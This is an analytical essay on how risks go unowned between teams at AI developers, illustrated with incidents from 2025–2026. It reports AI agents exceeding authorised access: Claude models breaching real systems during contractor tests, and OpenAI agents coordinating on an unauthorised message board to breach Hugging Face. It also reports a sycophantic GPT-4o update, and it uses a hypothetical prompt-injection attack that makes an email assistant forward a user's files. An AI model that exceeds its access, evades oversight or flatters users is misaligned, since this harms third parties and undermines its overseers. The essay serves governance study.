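# Gaps in risk coverage at AI developers and whether assigning risk owners can close them

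## What is a gap in risk coverage at an AI developer?

Companies that develop AI models divide the work of preventing harm among many teams. A gap in risk coverage is a risk that nobody manages, that two teams each leave to the other, or that the person in charge of it is unable to manage.

A hypothetical company is about to let its chat assistant read and send email for users. The safety team tests the model for several weeks without connecting it to a mailbox and finds that it refuses to write scams. The team expects the product team to test the finished feature. The product team sees in the safety team's report that the model passed, and spends its time on speed and bugs. Neither team checks whether a stranger could email a user hidden instructions that make the assistant forward the user's private files. Engineers on both teams know about this kind of attack, but each team believes the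 other has dealt with it.

### Who does what about risk

In *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, Jonas Schuett (2023) proposes how a developer could divide these duties and describes what teams at AI companies were doing when he wrote. His proposal starts from the three lines model, a scheme from banking and internal auditing that separates the people who take risks from those who advise them and those who check them.

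Research teams train the models. They also do much of the work of testing what a model can do, using structured tests called evaluations, and of changing its behaviour through further training. Engineering and product teams build the model into a product and choose which tools it gets and who has access. Schuett places the lowest level of responsibility for risk at a medium-sized laboratory with the lead of each research project. At a large technology company, he places it with the manager of each product or, where AI is only one part of a product, with whoever leads the development of that part, such as WaveNet, a speech model inside Google Assistant. A harm that appears only when a model is combined with a product, as in the email case, falls on the boundary between two such managers' responsibilities.

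Technical safety teams study how models fail and how to prevent it, but Schuett observes that they, like ethics, policy and governance teams, rarely consider themselves responsible for risk management. A product manager could easily fail to realise this.

Security teams keep intruders out and guard against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The email attack doesn't fit clearly within their job either, because the assistant reads a message and obeys it without anyone breaking into the company's network. A security engineer may call that a flaw in the model's behaviour, while a safety researcher may call it a security problem.

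Legal and compliance teams tell other teams what the law requires. In some companies they only advise, for instance by writing legal opinions, and in others they decide whether a product complies. Schuett classifies them differently depending on which they do. The difference matters because a colleague who mistakes an opinion for an approval will think somebody has cleared the feature. Policy teams typically deal with governments and write the rules on what customers may do with a model. Those rules have little effect until engineers build ways to detect violations.

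Large technology companies usually also have a risk management team and an internal audit team. The audit team is independent of management and tests whether the company's risk management works. According to Schuett, the risk teams dealt mostly with risks to the business, such as lawsuits and loss of reputation, and the auditors often neglected the risks AI poses to society. Medium-sized laboratories usually had neither team in 2023, though OpenAI had just set up a team called Preparedness.

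The board sits above all of them and oversees management. It can replace the chief executive or block a partnership. But its outside directors work part-time and depend heavily on what executives tell them, so they are unlikely to hear about a risk that no team reports.

### Risk, control and risk owner

The standard vocabulary for risk comes from ISO, the worldwide federation of national standards bodies. Its guidelines, *Risk management* (ISO 31000, 2018), define risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". By this definition, harm to outsiders is a risk for a company only to the extent that it affects something the company is trying to achieve. A developer that wants to grow and avoid lawsuits will count a leak of users' files as a risk, because users sue. It may overlook a harm spread thinly over millions of people who will never sue.

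A control is any measure that maintains or modifies a risk. At an AI developer, this could be a test, a filter on model outputs, or an approval step before launch.

ISO's *Risk management* (2021), the final draft of a vocabulary that accompanies the guidelines, defines a risk owner as a "person or entity with the accountability and authority to manage risk". The 2018 guidelines are narrower, since they call for top management to identify individuals. The narrower reading is better for finding gaps, because a department can formally own a risk while each of its members waits for another to act. The guidelines' wording may change, as a third edition of ISO's *Risk management* is in committee draft.

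By this definition, a risk owner must have both accountability and authority. Someone who must answer for the email feature but cannot hold back its launch lacks authority, and an executive who can stop the launch but will not have to answer for leaked files lacks accountability.

Owning a risk is also different from doing the work on it. A tester may run the attack and an engineer may build the filter, while the head of the assistant product is accountable for the result. *Risk Owner*, a glossary entry from the European digital identity project eSSIF-Lab, says that whoever owns an objective also owns its risks, and remains their owner even if others do the work. It adds that delegating the work creates further risks, which people often overlook. In the email case, the product manager who relied on the safety team's report had in effect delegated a task without checking that anyone had accepted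 it.

ISO makes the same distinction for the whole organisation. Everyone is responsible for managing risk, top management is accountable for managing it, and oversight bodies such as a board are accountable for overseeing that management. Making everyone responsible is harmless when top management and oversight bodies are also accountable, but without that accountability the organisation would be much like the invented company.

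An outsider would look for such assignments in an AI developer's frontier safety framework. This is the company's published policy on how it tests its most capable models for severe risks, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and what safeguards it will apply in response. Many of these policies set capability thresholds at which stronger safeguards become necessary, and conditions under which the company will halt a release or further development.

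*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, compared twelve such policies and found accountability provisions in all of them. METR counted stated intentions to set up internal or external oversight, which requires less than naming an owner for each risk. *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), by the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning nonprofit, compared developers' safety practices and found that the updated frameworks of five large developers sometimes did not make clear who had the authority to make decisions. The frameworks also concentrate on a short list of severe dangers. Most of them would not cover an assistant leaking one user's files, so that risk would need an owner elsewhere in the company.

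OpenAI's arrangements show how different people can be responsible for advice, decisions and oversight. Under version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group of company leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, oversees the framework and recommends safeguards. It also assesses the remaining risk and advises on whether a model is safe enough to deploy. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that this advice goes to OpenAI's leadership. A committee of the board can delay a major release until safety concerns are resolved, according to a progress report by OpenAI (2025). On ISO's definition, the advisory group does not own the risk unless it also has the authority to act on its own advice, though an employee who heard that it "oversees" the framework might think it does.

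### Three causes of gaps, and what follows from them

Schuett names three ways a gap can arise. First, there may be nobody responsible for a risk. His example is a blind spot for diffuse risks, which no single product or project produces. Second, it may be unclear who is responsible, as when two teams each wrongly assume that the other is handling the risk. Third, the responsible person may be unable to manage the risk effectively because they lack expertise, information or time.

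The email case is an example of unclear responsibility, but small changes would turn it into either of the other two kinds of gap. If no one at the company had ever thought about hidden instructions, the risk would have no owner. If the company had assigned it to a product manager with no security training and a launch in nine days, the owner could do little about it. This last gap is the hardest to see from outside, because a list of risks and owners would show a name in the right place. Owners need authority as well as expertise, information and time, although Schuett does not list authority among his examples. A manager who understands the attack perfectly but cannot postpone the launch is no better placed to deal with it than one with no security training.

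These gaps need different remedies. An unowned risk needs an owner. If two teams each leave a risk to the other, someone needs to decide which team is responsible for it. Schuett advises against splitting ultimate responsibility for AI risk between two or more executives, mainly because doing so can dilute it. An owner who cannot cope needs time, training or power, which appointing a second owner would not provide.

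According to Schuett, a gap can cause a company's risk management to miss a risk. The company's assessment of the whole system is then wrong, and it may judge the total risk acceptable when it is not. As a result, it may respond inadequately, for example by releasing an unsafe system without sufficient precautions.

Suppose the company will launch a feature if it expects fewer than five serious incidents a year. The risks on its list add up to three. The hidden-instruction attack would add four, but it isn't on anyone's list, so the people at the launch meeting see a total of three and approve a feature whose true total is seven. This can happen even if every estimate they see is correct, because leaving a risk out has the same effect as estimating it at zero.

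Schuett slightly overstates the first step when he writes that a risk without sufficient coverage "cannot be identified". That is true of a risk nobody has thought of, but in the email case both teams have identified the attack, and each wrongly believes the other has a control against it. This may be worse than overlooking the risk, because anyone who raises the question at the launch meeting will be told that the attack is already being handled. A gap also doesn't always lead to harm, since a filter that engineers built for another purpose might stop the attack.

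Nobody knows how often gaps occur at AI developers. Schuett considers the objection that they are rare and concern only minor risks, because companies have found other ways to deal with the major ones. He replies that the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, has numerous entries, several of them classed as moderate or severe, and that at least some of these incidents plausibly had to do with gaps. He concedes that there seems to be no public data on this and that the issue "remains speculative". He is right to concede this, because a count of incidents shows only that harm occurred, and finding out who was supposed to prevent it requires investigating each case.

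### What a gap is not

A control can fail even when its owner is competent and has done the job. Suppose a security engineer owns the email risk and installs a filter that blocks outgoing attachments, but an attacker gets around it by having the assistant paste the files into the body of the message. The company needs a better filter, but the risk had an owner throughout, and that owner is responsible for building one. ISO notes in its definition of a control that controls may not always have the intended effect. The case is less clear if the owner never had time to test the filter, because the failure is then a symptom of what Schuett classifies as an owner who is unable to manage the risk.

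A company may also know about a risk and decide to accept it. SNIA's *risk acceptance*, an entry in a data storage association's dictionary, uses an ISO guide's definition, an "informed decision to take a particular risk". Accepted risks remain subject to monitoring and review. If the head of the assistant product had read a description of the attack, judged it unlikely, and launched with a plan to watch for it, the decision might have been a bad one, but there would have been no gap. In the invented case, the teams made no decision about the risk. The two situations look alike from outside because the product goes out with the weakness in both, so one has to ask who made the decision and what that person knew to tell them apart. An accepted risk can become a gap later, for instance if the person who accepted it leaves and nobody takes over the monitoring.

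Philosophers use the similar phrase "responsibility gap" for a problem about blame after the event. A machine that learns may do something that neither its makers nor its users could foresee or control, and then it can seem that no human deserves the blame. A gap in risk coverage concerns who has the duty to prevent harm beforehand. A company can close this gap by giving someone the task and the means to carry it out, without settling the philosophical question. The invented company has a gap in coverage but poses no great puzzle about blame, because its engineers knew of the attack and either team could have tested for it.

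## Why do risks fall between teams?

In the email case, two competent teams left a known attack untested, and each had a sensible reason to think the other was dealing with it. Philosophers, psychologists, sociologists and security researchers have studied how well-meaning people leave such gaps. Little of their evidence comes from AI developers, so applying it there involves some guesswork.

### Many hands

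The political philosopher Dennis Thompson described the "problem of many hands" in government, where so many officials contribute to a policy in so many ways that it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible for it. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), he argued that the usual responses, which rely on hierarchical or collective responsibility, distort what responsibility means. In *Accountability in a computerized society* (1996), Nissenbaum applied the idea to computing and listed many hands as the first of four barriers to accountability, along with bugs, blaming the computer, and companies owning software without being liable for it.

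Risks can fall between teams when several teams contribute to the same harm. Suppose a chat assistant encourages a user's false belief that his neighbours are spying on him. One team chose the training text, another trained the model to give answers that people rate highly, and a third added a memory, so the assistant brings up the neighbours every day. The harm might not have happened if any one of these contributions had been missing, but no team intended the assistant to encourage delusions, and each can blame the other two.

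Problems with assigning blame can contribute to gaps in risk coverage. Thompson (2017) argues in *Designing Responsibility* that blaming people who could not have prevented a harm, or excusing people who could have, weakens the incentives to act responsibly. If the team that built an AI system's memory expects that nobody will trace a harm back to them, they have less reason to look for harms.

Thompson also discusses the excuse "If I don't do it, someone else will", which is often true in organisations because one employee can usually replace another. A reviewer might justify approving a model by saying that a colleague would have approved it anyway. Thompson replies that if this excuses the reviewer, it also excuses the colleague and everyone else in turn, leaving no one responsible. He would count the reviewer's approval as a cause of the harm if, with nobody else ready to approve the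 model, the harm could not have happened without it.

Scholars disagree about how deep the problem goes. Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, think that philosophers have been too quick to conclude that there are gaps in individual responsibility when people act together. Thompson himself believes that investigators can often find responsible individuals if they describe the outcome narrowly enough. For example, it may be impossible to say who caused "the harm from the assistant", but much easier to find out who decided to release the memory feature without testing it on conversations with distressed users.

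### Diffusion of responsibility

People may also do less about a danger when they know that others could act. The best-known evidence is an experiment that followed the 1964 murder of Kitty Genovese in New York. The *New York Times* reported that 38 witnesses had failed to help her, but later researchers have questioned that account.

In *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, Darley and Latané (1968) put students in separate rooms to discuss college life over an intercom. The other voices were recordings, including one of a man who said he was prone to seizures and later seemed to have one. Only one microphone worked at a time, so the students could not find out how anyone else was responding.

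Of the 13 students who believed that they alone could hear the man's fit, 85% went for help before it ended. The figure was 62% among the 26 who thought one other person was listening, and 31% among the 13 who thought there were four others. Many of the students who stayed in their rooms had trembling hands and asked the experimenter whether the man was all right. They seemed concerned, and Darley and Latané believed they were still deciding what to do. Students in the larger groups said that the presence of others had not affected what they did. If employees are equally unaware of the effect, a company will not discover it by asking them whether they are relying on one another.

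The victim was more likely to get help than the 31% suggests, because he needed only one person to act. Darley and Latané calculated the chance that at least one of n witnesses helps as 1 − (1 − P)ⁿ, where P is each witness's chance of helping. With five witnesses at 31% each, that chance is about 84%, almost the same as for a single witness. But the larger group was slower. After 45 seconds, the chance that someone had helped was about 50% with a lone witness and zero in the hypothetical groups of five. Such a delay could matter a great deal at a developer with a launch date, since help after the launch may come too late.

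Later research supports the bystander effect but shows that it depends on the situation. *The Bystander-Effect* (Fischer, Krueger and colleagues, 2011) combined 105 results from more than 7,700 participants and found that the presence of others reduced helping by about a third of a standard deviation, a small to medium effect. The effect was weaker when the situation seemed dangerous and when the bystanders were not strangers. In an earlier experiment by Fischer's group, which the British Psychological Society reported, participants saw a man become violent towards a woman. When he was small and thin, 50% of participants who were alone went to help, compared with 6% of those with company. When he was large and looked dangerous, the figures were 44% and 40%.

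Philpot, Liebst and colleagues (2019), in *Would I be Helped?*, studied security camera footage of 219 public conflicts in Britain, the Netherlands and South Africa. At least one bystander stepped in 91% of the time, and each additional bystander made it more likely that somebody would. This is compatible with the laboratory result, because the chance that somebody helps can rise with the number of bystanders even if each person becomes less willing to help.

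Staff at an AI developer are more like bystanders listening over an intercom than bystanders watching a fight in the street, who can see whether anyone has stepped in. For example, an engineer might notice a strange line in a test log that forty colleagues can also read. The line could be a sign that the model is behaving deceptively, or it could be a formatting error. The engineer can't tell whether anyone else is looking into it, and nothing about it feels like an emergency. However, colleagues know each other, which should weaken the bystander effect.

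### When extra checkers make things worse

Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, warned that adding guards to a nuclear site could make it less secure. Experts had urged the United States Congress to add guards at these sites after the attacks of September 11, 2001. A company that worries about missing a risk will be tempted to do something similar by adding another reviewer.

Sagan gives several reasons why adding guards may not improve security. Guards make less effort when they expect the others to do the job, which he calls social shirking. Each new guard might also be an insider working for the attackers, and a single insider could defeat the whole force. Engineers call this kind of fault, which disables all the backups at once, a common-mode error. Finally, people who feel safer may take more risks, which he calls overcompensation.

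The same could happen with checks before a model's release. Suppose one checker catches 90% of faults. The company replaces this person with three who work independently, and each puts in less effort because two others are also checking. If each now catches only 50%, the chance that all three miss a fault is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%, compared with 10% for the single checker.

These numbers are invented, and the result depends on how much the checkers slacken. If all three kept catching 90% of faults, they would miss only one in a thousand. They would do better than the single checker as long as each caught more than about 54%. Both figures assume that the checkers miss faults independently. If all three run the same set of test questions, a fault that those questions don't reveal will get past all of them, however hard they work.

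Matthew Bunn, a nuclear security specialist, made a similar objection to Sagan's own figures. In one of Sagan's models, a lone guard is 75% effective, and each added guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. In *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, Bunn (2004) instead had each new guard reduce the others' effectiveness by 15% of its current level, and then tried 5%. If the guards succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is as follows.

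| Guards | Each new guard costs 15 points | Each costs 15% of the current level | Each costs 5% of the current level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

The best number of guards is two under Sagan's assumption, and six are useless. Under Bunn's milder assumptions, extra guards help for longer and then make little difference. Bunn noted that no public data showed how strong these effects are. More than a decade later, at a panel recorded in CISAC's *Insider Threats* (2017), Sagan described the exchange as "more theoretical" and said it had made both men realise that good empirical work on insider threats was lacking.

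The little evidence available consists of simulations and anecdotes. In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan (2007) built a computer model of a security force using Sagan's ideas. In the model, adding guards backfired because of insiders. Shirking led to wasted effort and made the insider problem worse. Overcompensation alone didn't cause a backfire. The simulation can show that Sagan's argument is coherent, but not that real guards behave this way.

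More than 100 people took part in reviews of NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which crashed, apparently because somebody had installed switches upside down. In *With safety and security, more can be less*, the design researcher Don Norman (2004) suspects that the reviewers missed the fault partly because there were so many of them. He may be right, but nobody knows whether ten reviewers would have found it.

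Bunn adds that having more people can make each of them more effective. Some guards at American nuclear plants said they would probably run from an attack because they would be hopelessly outgunned, but a larger force might stay and fight. Similarly, a safety reviewer who would give in alone might keep opposing a launch that the rest of the company wants if two other reviewers opposed it too.

Schuett argues that duplicated work can prevent gaps, though it costs money, and that for catastrophic risks companies should accept too much coverage rather than risk too little. But he also advises large technology companies against setting up a separate risk team for AI alongside their existing one, because responsibility could become diffuse. The two pieces of advice are compatible if several people check for a risk while one person is accountable for whether the checks are good enough. That person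 would need to look at what each checker finds, since their signatures would look the same whether they had worked hard or slackened.

### Handovers

Gaps also open between teams that work on a model one after another, from training to monitoring after release. When one team hands the model to the next, it may not pass on everything it knows about the model.

Suppose a safety team tests a model in March and reports that it refuses requests for help with fraud. The team states on page nine of the report that it tested only short conversations in English. In April, another group trains the model further to make it follow instructions more closely. In May, the product team launches it in twelve languages and attaches the March report to its launch request. The report is accurate for the model tested in March, but nobody decided whether the April training called for a new test, because nobody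 had been asked to.

Thompson describes the same problem in the design of organisations. An organisation's design results from many decisions over a long time, and some of the people who made them have left. The only people who knew about a defect may have lacked the power to fix it. At an AI developer, the person who knew why the company added a filter may have moved to another project by the time an engineer removes it to make the product faster.

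### What one team can see of another

The sociologist Diane Vaughan used the term "structural secrecy" in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of the space shuttle that broke apart in 1986. She meant that the way an organisation divides its work can hide information from the people who need it, even when nobody is trying to conceal anything. Specialists know things that other departments can't easily interpret, and reports lose detail on their way up the hierarchy. On the evening before the launch, engineers at the company that made the shuttle's booster rockets advised against flying in the cold because rubber seals in the boosters might fail. Their managers overruled them, and the most senior officials who approved the launch never heard of the objection.

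A safety team at an AI developer may be in the same position as those officials. It might receive a summary saying that the model refused 98% of dangerous requests, without learning that the testers tried each one only once. Schuett mentions a related criticism of the three lines model, that people who monitor risk may not realise they see only what the teams they monitor choose to show them. They may also lack the expertise to challenge what they are shown. They will then believe they have checked a risk when they have only checked a description of it, and other teams will rely on that check.

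Closer oversight only partly solves this. Thompson wants overseers to be independent and knowledgeable, but observes that the two can conflict. Useful knowledge often comes from colleagues who have become friends over the years, so overseers who want to know more may have to depend more on the people they oversee. A safety researcher who sits with the product team will hear about a shortcut sooner than one in another building, but may find it harder to report.

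### Rewards for shipping

All of these causes get worse if a company rewards people for launching products but gives them little credit for finding problems. Schuett cites a criticism of the three lines model that the people who take risks have historically had an incentive to put profits before reducing those risks. Norman offers a less cynical explanation, that the most dedicated employees are often the ones who get around safety measures, because doing so ensures they finish on time, while an accident is only possible.

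Such incentives can leave a risk without an owner even after somebody has noticed it. An engineer may avoid asking who owns the hidden-instruction attack, because the answer could be "you do, since you raised it", which would mean extra work and a later launch.

For *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality* (2021), Bogdana Rakova and colleagues interviewed 26 practitioners from 19 organisations, and the practitioners' accounts suggest that the problem is real. Many said that their work on responsible AI began only after outside pressure, such as bad press, and that incentives didn't reward it.

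For *Investigating Practices and Opportunities for Cross-functional Collaboration around AI Fairness in Industry Practice*, Wesley Deng and colleagues (2023) held interviews and design workshops with 23 practitioners from 17 companies. People in different roles understood and evaluated fairness differently, and some participants spent their time bridging those differences. Practitioners who lacked resources often attached fairness work to something the company already required, such as a privacy assessment, though they worried that this compromised the fairness work. A fairness check attached this way could also be lost, because whoever later shortens the privacy assessment may not know that the check depends on it.

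Sanna Ali and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, interviewed technology workers whose job was to bring ethics into product development. These workers struggled to get attention in companies organised around launches, and found it hard to express their results in the metrics the companies rewarded. Frequent reorganisations also cut them off from the colleagues and knowledge they relied on. This is similar to the handover problem, except that the teams changed instead of the model.

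These studies describe companies before developers began publishing frontier safety frameworks, and they mostly concern fairness and ethics rather than dangers such as AI helping with cyberattacks. People who agree to an interview about obstacles may have faced more of them than their colleagues. The studies therefore can't show how common gaps are at developers now. Employees might also leave an unowned risk alone to protect themselves. Ali and colleagues found that people who raised ethical problems took on considerable personal risk, especially if they came from marginalised backgrounds.

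## What do known incidents show about missing or unclear ownership?

Enough is publicly known about five incidents from 2025 and 2026 to ask who was supposed to prevent them. Most of the evidence comes from the companies involved, which describe their tests and procedures in some detail but rarely name the person who made a decision.

### The flattering GPT-4o update

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in its chatbot ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, agreed with their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions, which OpenAI calls sycophancy. The problem was clear by 27 April, and the company started restoring the previous version the next day.

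OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the company had no specific test for sycophancy before it launched the update, although staff had discussed the risk for some time and OpenAI's published rules for its models discourage it. Safety evaluations could block a launch, but they mostly covered harm that a malicious user might cause. Other automated tests measured personality and skills such as maths and coding, and a small trial suggested that users liked the update. Experienced model designers also talked to the model to get a feel for it. OpenAI researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on chatbots, but the company had not yet made their work part of the launch process.

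The update combined several changes, including training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and better use of the chatbot's memory. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the training signal that had been limiting sycophancy. Even if each change had had a careful owner, all of the owners might still have missed the problem, because it came from combining the changes.

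Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI weighed this impression against good results from the automated tests and the user trial, and decided to launch the model. It later called this the wrong decision.

A missing owner is the cause that fits best. People at OpenAI knew about sycophancy and some studied related problems, but in the company's account nobody had the job of checking for it before a launch. OpenAI considered the testers' doubts before going ahead, but this wasn't an informed decision to accept the risk, because the people who decided had heard that something felt off, not that the model would encourage users' anger. The testers had no power to hold back the launch, and OpenAI doesn't say who did, so an outsider can't tell whether one person or a group was responsible for the decision.

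Afterwards OpenAI began adding sycophancy tests to its launch process. It also promised to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence is testers' impressions. It said it would explicitly approve a model's behaviour for each launch, too. This last change comes closest to assigning an owner, although OpenAI didn't say who would have to give the approval.

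### Meta's chatbot rules

In August 2025, Reuters revealed an internal Meta document, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", which set out what the company's chatbots could say. It allowed them to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. According to the Reuters report, which Global News carried, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the rules.

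Meta confirmed that the document was authentic and removed the passages about children after Reuters asked about them. The technology news site The Decoder reported that Meta spokesperson Andy Stone called such content "inconsistent with our policies". In a letter to Meta, US senator Edward Markey noted that the company had described the passage as an error, but he still found its inclusion inexplicable.

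If it was an error, the number of approvals may help explain it. A lawyer might review the document for legal liability, an engineer for practicality, and a policy specialist for likely political reactions. Each could approve it in good faith, assuming that somebody else had considered the effect on children. The document ran to more than 200 pages, so all four people could have signed it without reading the passage. Responsibility would then have been unclear, and each reviewer may have taken less care because others were also checking, as Sagan feared would happen with additional guards.

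But the reviewers may have read the passage and decided to allow it. In that case someone was managing the risk, but badly, so there was no gap in coverage. Stone's statement suggests an error, though a company facing public anger has an obvious reason to prefer that explanation. The reports don't show what each department's approval covered or who was responsible for children's safety, so we can't confirm or rule out any of the three causes.

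The Decoder reported that Meta later changed its chatbots so that they would not discuss self-harm or romance with teenagers. This change and the deletion of the passages altered what the chatbots may say, but did not settle who checks the rules for danger to children. The same reviewers could miss a similar mistake elsewhere in the document.

### Who answers for a contractor's test environment?

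Developers test whether their models could carry out cyberattacks by having them break into mock targets. Some hire outside companies to run these tests. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July 2026 that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' real systems during such tests (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026).

The contractor was Irregular, a cybersecurity testing company. Martin (2026), in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, reported that Anthropic blamed a "misunderstanding" with Irregular, which had left the test machines open to the internet while the models had been told they had no access. Other customers had the same problem. Infosecurity Magazine's *Meta Joins OpenAI and Anthropic in Reporting AI Exploit Incident* reports that OpenAI disclosed a case involving Irregular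 in a 4 August update, and that Meta said it had learned of its own case from the contractor.

Responsibility can be unclear between two organisations, as when a developer believes that its contractor has disconnected the machines, while the contractor believes that the developer wants them connected. This is the same problem as in the email case, except that the two teams have a contract. In OpenAI's test with Irregular, a made-up target also shared its name with a real website. Checking for that takes a minute, but someone has to know that they are responsible for doing it.

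The customers described the fault differently. Anthropic said in a statement quoted in *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies* (Mexico Business News), "We are approaching the fixes as if the responsibility were ours alone." Meta attributed the misconfiguration to Irregular, according to *Meta AI model accesses internet to hack into a company* (Pardesi and Dey, 2026). Irregular called Meta's case the "exact same" issue that Anthropic had disclosed. Anthropic's position fits better with the eSSIF-Lab glossary's principle that whoever owns an objective keeps its risks when others do the work. The developers wanted to know what their models could do, and they chose to test them on someone else's machines. But "as if" leaves open whether Anthropic thinks the responsibility really was its own.

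None of these statements identifies who had to verify that the machines were isolated before a test began. If an Irregular engineer had that job and did it badly, the risk had an owner and a control failed. If someone at a developer had it but couldn't inspect the contractor's machines, that owner couldn't manage the risk. SC Media's commentary *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* argues that testing contracts typically define the targets, exclusions and stopping conditions, while both parties assume the environment works as they believe it does. It suggests that a customer should later be able to find out whether a faulty configuration affected its tests.

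Detection also took a long time. The earliest Anthropic incident dates from April, but the company started reviewing its test records only on 23 July, after OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face breach. Anthropic found all three incidents by the next day, in a review that covered more than 141,000 test runs. The speed suggests that nobody had been assigned to search before, although the search may have been quick only because the reviewers now knew what to look for. Two of the affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed anything either.

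Irregular traced its customers' disclosures to a single faulty test scenario. This was a common-mode error of the kind Sagan warned about. Each developer may have thought its testing was separate from its competitors', but they shared a contractor. Irregular declined to tell Martin whether the fault had affected other clients.

Anthropic suspended all its cyber evaluations on the day its review began and notified the affected organisations and Irregular on 27 July. An AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) also lists a temporary halt in training, stronger security and organisational changes. Irregular fixed the scenario and has worked on improving setup documentation and rechecking its environments. Meta promised a full retrospective. Better documentation should help prevent misunderstandings, provided someone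 on each side has to read it and confirm that it is right.

### The Hugging Face breach

The best-documented of the five incidents happened in July 2026, during an internal cyber evaluation that OpenAI was running itself. OpenAI's agents, which are models that act by themselves using tools, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board and about 700 of them had joined the attack.

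OpenAI published a technical report on the incident in August 2026, along with a summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*. Together they give the following sequence of events.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI staff found | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board and cases of forbidden internet access | OpenAI doesn't say whom the team told |
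| 27 June | Responders to a security alert traced unusual activity, including a message board, to a cyber evaluation | On-call staff advised that the evaluation didn't need to stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that agents had compromised an internal service | They took the service offline and tightened its security, and cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July |
| 17 July | OpenAI had learned that Hugging Face had announced a breach | It contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether OpenAI's own data was affected |
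| 19–20 July | A new alert led staff to evidence that OpenAI's agents were involved | They began shutting down the evaluation and informed Hugging Face |

The agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, after staff had noticed signs of trouble three times. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarised the technical report as showing that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

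The people who led the response on 5 July were responsible for detecting and handling incidents, but OpenAI says they were unaware of the message board and its significance. One team had seen the board in May, and other responders had identified it eight days before 5 July. The leaders therefore seem to be an example of owners who lack the information to manage a risk. They repaired the damaged service, which was sensible given what they knew, and the evaluations started again. The senior officials in Vaughan's study of the Challenger launch were in a similar position.

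Responsibility was probably unclear as well. OpenAI writes that agents' behaviour doesn't always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident and that understanding it can take several specialist teams. A security engineer who sees agents leaving each other notes may regard it as odd model behaviour for the alignment researchers, who study whether models do what people intend, while an alignment researcher who hears of a compromised service may leave it to security. OpenAI doesn't say this happened, but it chose the remedies a company would choose if it had.

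OpenAI's automated monitors also did not run on the evaluations in this incident, although the company already used them to read the reasoning of many models during training and of most coding agents its staff used. The company had also left out several safeguards that it applies to its public products, partly to measure what the models could do without them. OpenAI doesn't identify who, if anyone, had to decide what should replace those safeguards during a test.

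OpenAI's new plan addresses ownership more directly than the changes in the earlier cases. The company is writing rules for when staff must escalate a concern and which teams must respond. It also intends to clarify who may pause an activity, isolate a system, notify outsiders and approve a restart. For the most severe alerts, responders should now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In June, the on-call staff had considered whether stopping was necessary. Under the new rule, they should stop the evaluation if they are unsure, so an employee no longer has to persuade others that stopping is necessary.

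Outsiders have only OpenAI's account of who saw which warning, and METR's investigation can't confirm it. METR took no payment and had access to more than a thousand records of what the agents did, but its investigation didn't cover the earlier incidents in training, OpenAI's own investigation or OpenAI's planned remedies. METR also hadn't seen OpenAI's report before publication.

### Telling Australia about the Medicare portal

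Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system, without authorisation and retrieved non-public data. OpenAI told the government it had found no evidence of access to patients' records.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses emails and text messages that a minister released on 23 November 2026 to reconstruct what happened after the incident. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, 54 days after it happened, during a review of billions of earlier agent runs. OpenAI then took at least another 29 days to tell Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. On 10 September, it emailed an address for cybersecurity tips from the public, and staff noticed the email the next day.

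OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October. He said OpenAI had waited to contact those affected because it wanted a fuller picture first, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He also agreed that the agency might never have discovered the breach if OpenAI hadn't emailed.

If somebody with the authority to notify the agency chose to wait, the delay was a poor decision by an owner. Kwon does not identify such a person in his explanation. It is also possible that the security team recorded the incident and nobody had the duty to tell the victim. OpenAI's technical report gives some support to this reading. On 26 August, two weeks after the security team documented the Medicare incident, the company listed notifying affected parties among the decisions for which it still had to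 clarify who decides. The email to Services Australia was sent two weeks later.

A shortage of time may have contributed. OpenAI has informed more than 100 organisations worldwide, so whoever handled the notifications may have had a backlog. Anthropic notified the organisations affected by its tests within three days of identifying the incidents, but it had only three to deal with. Kwon didn't give lack of time as the reason, however, and the public evidence doesn't show which of the three causes applied.

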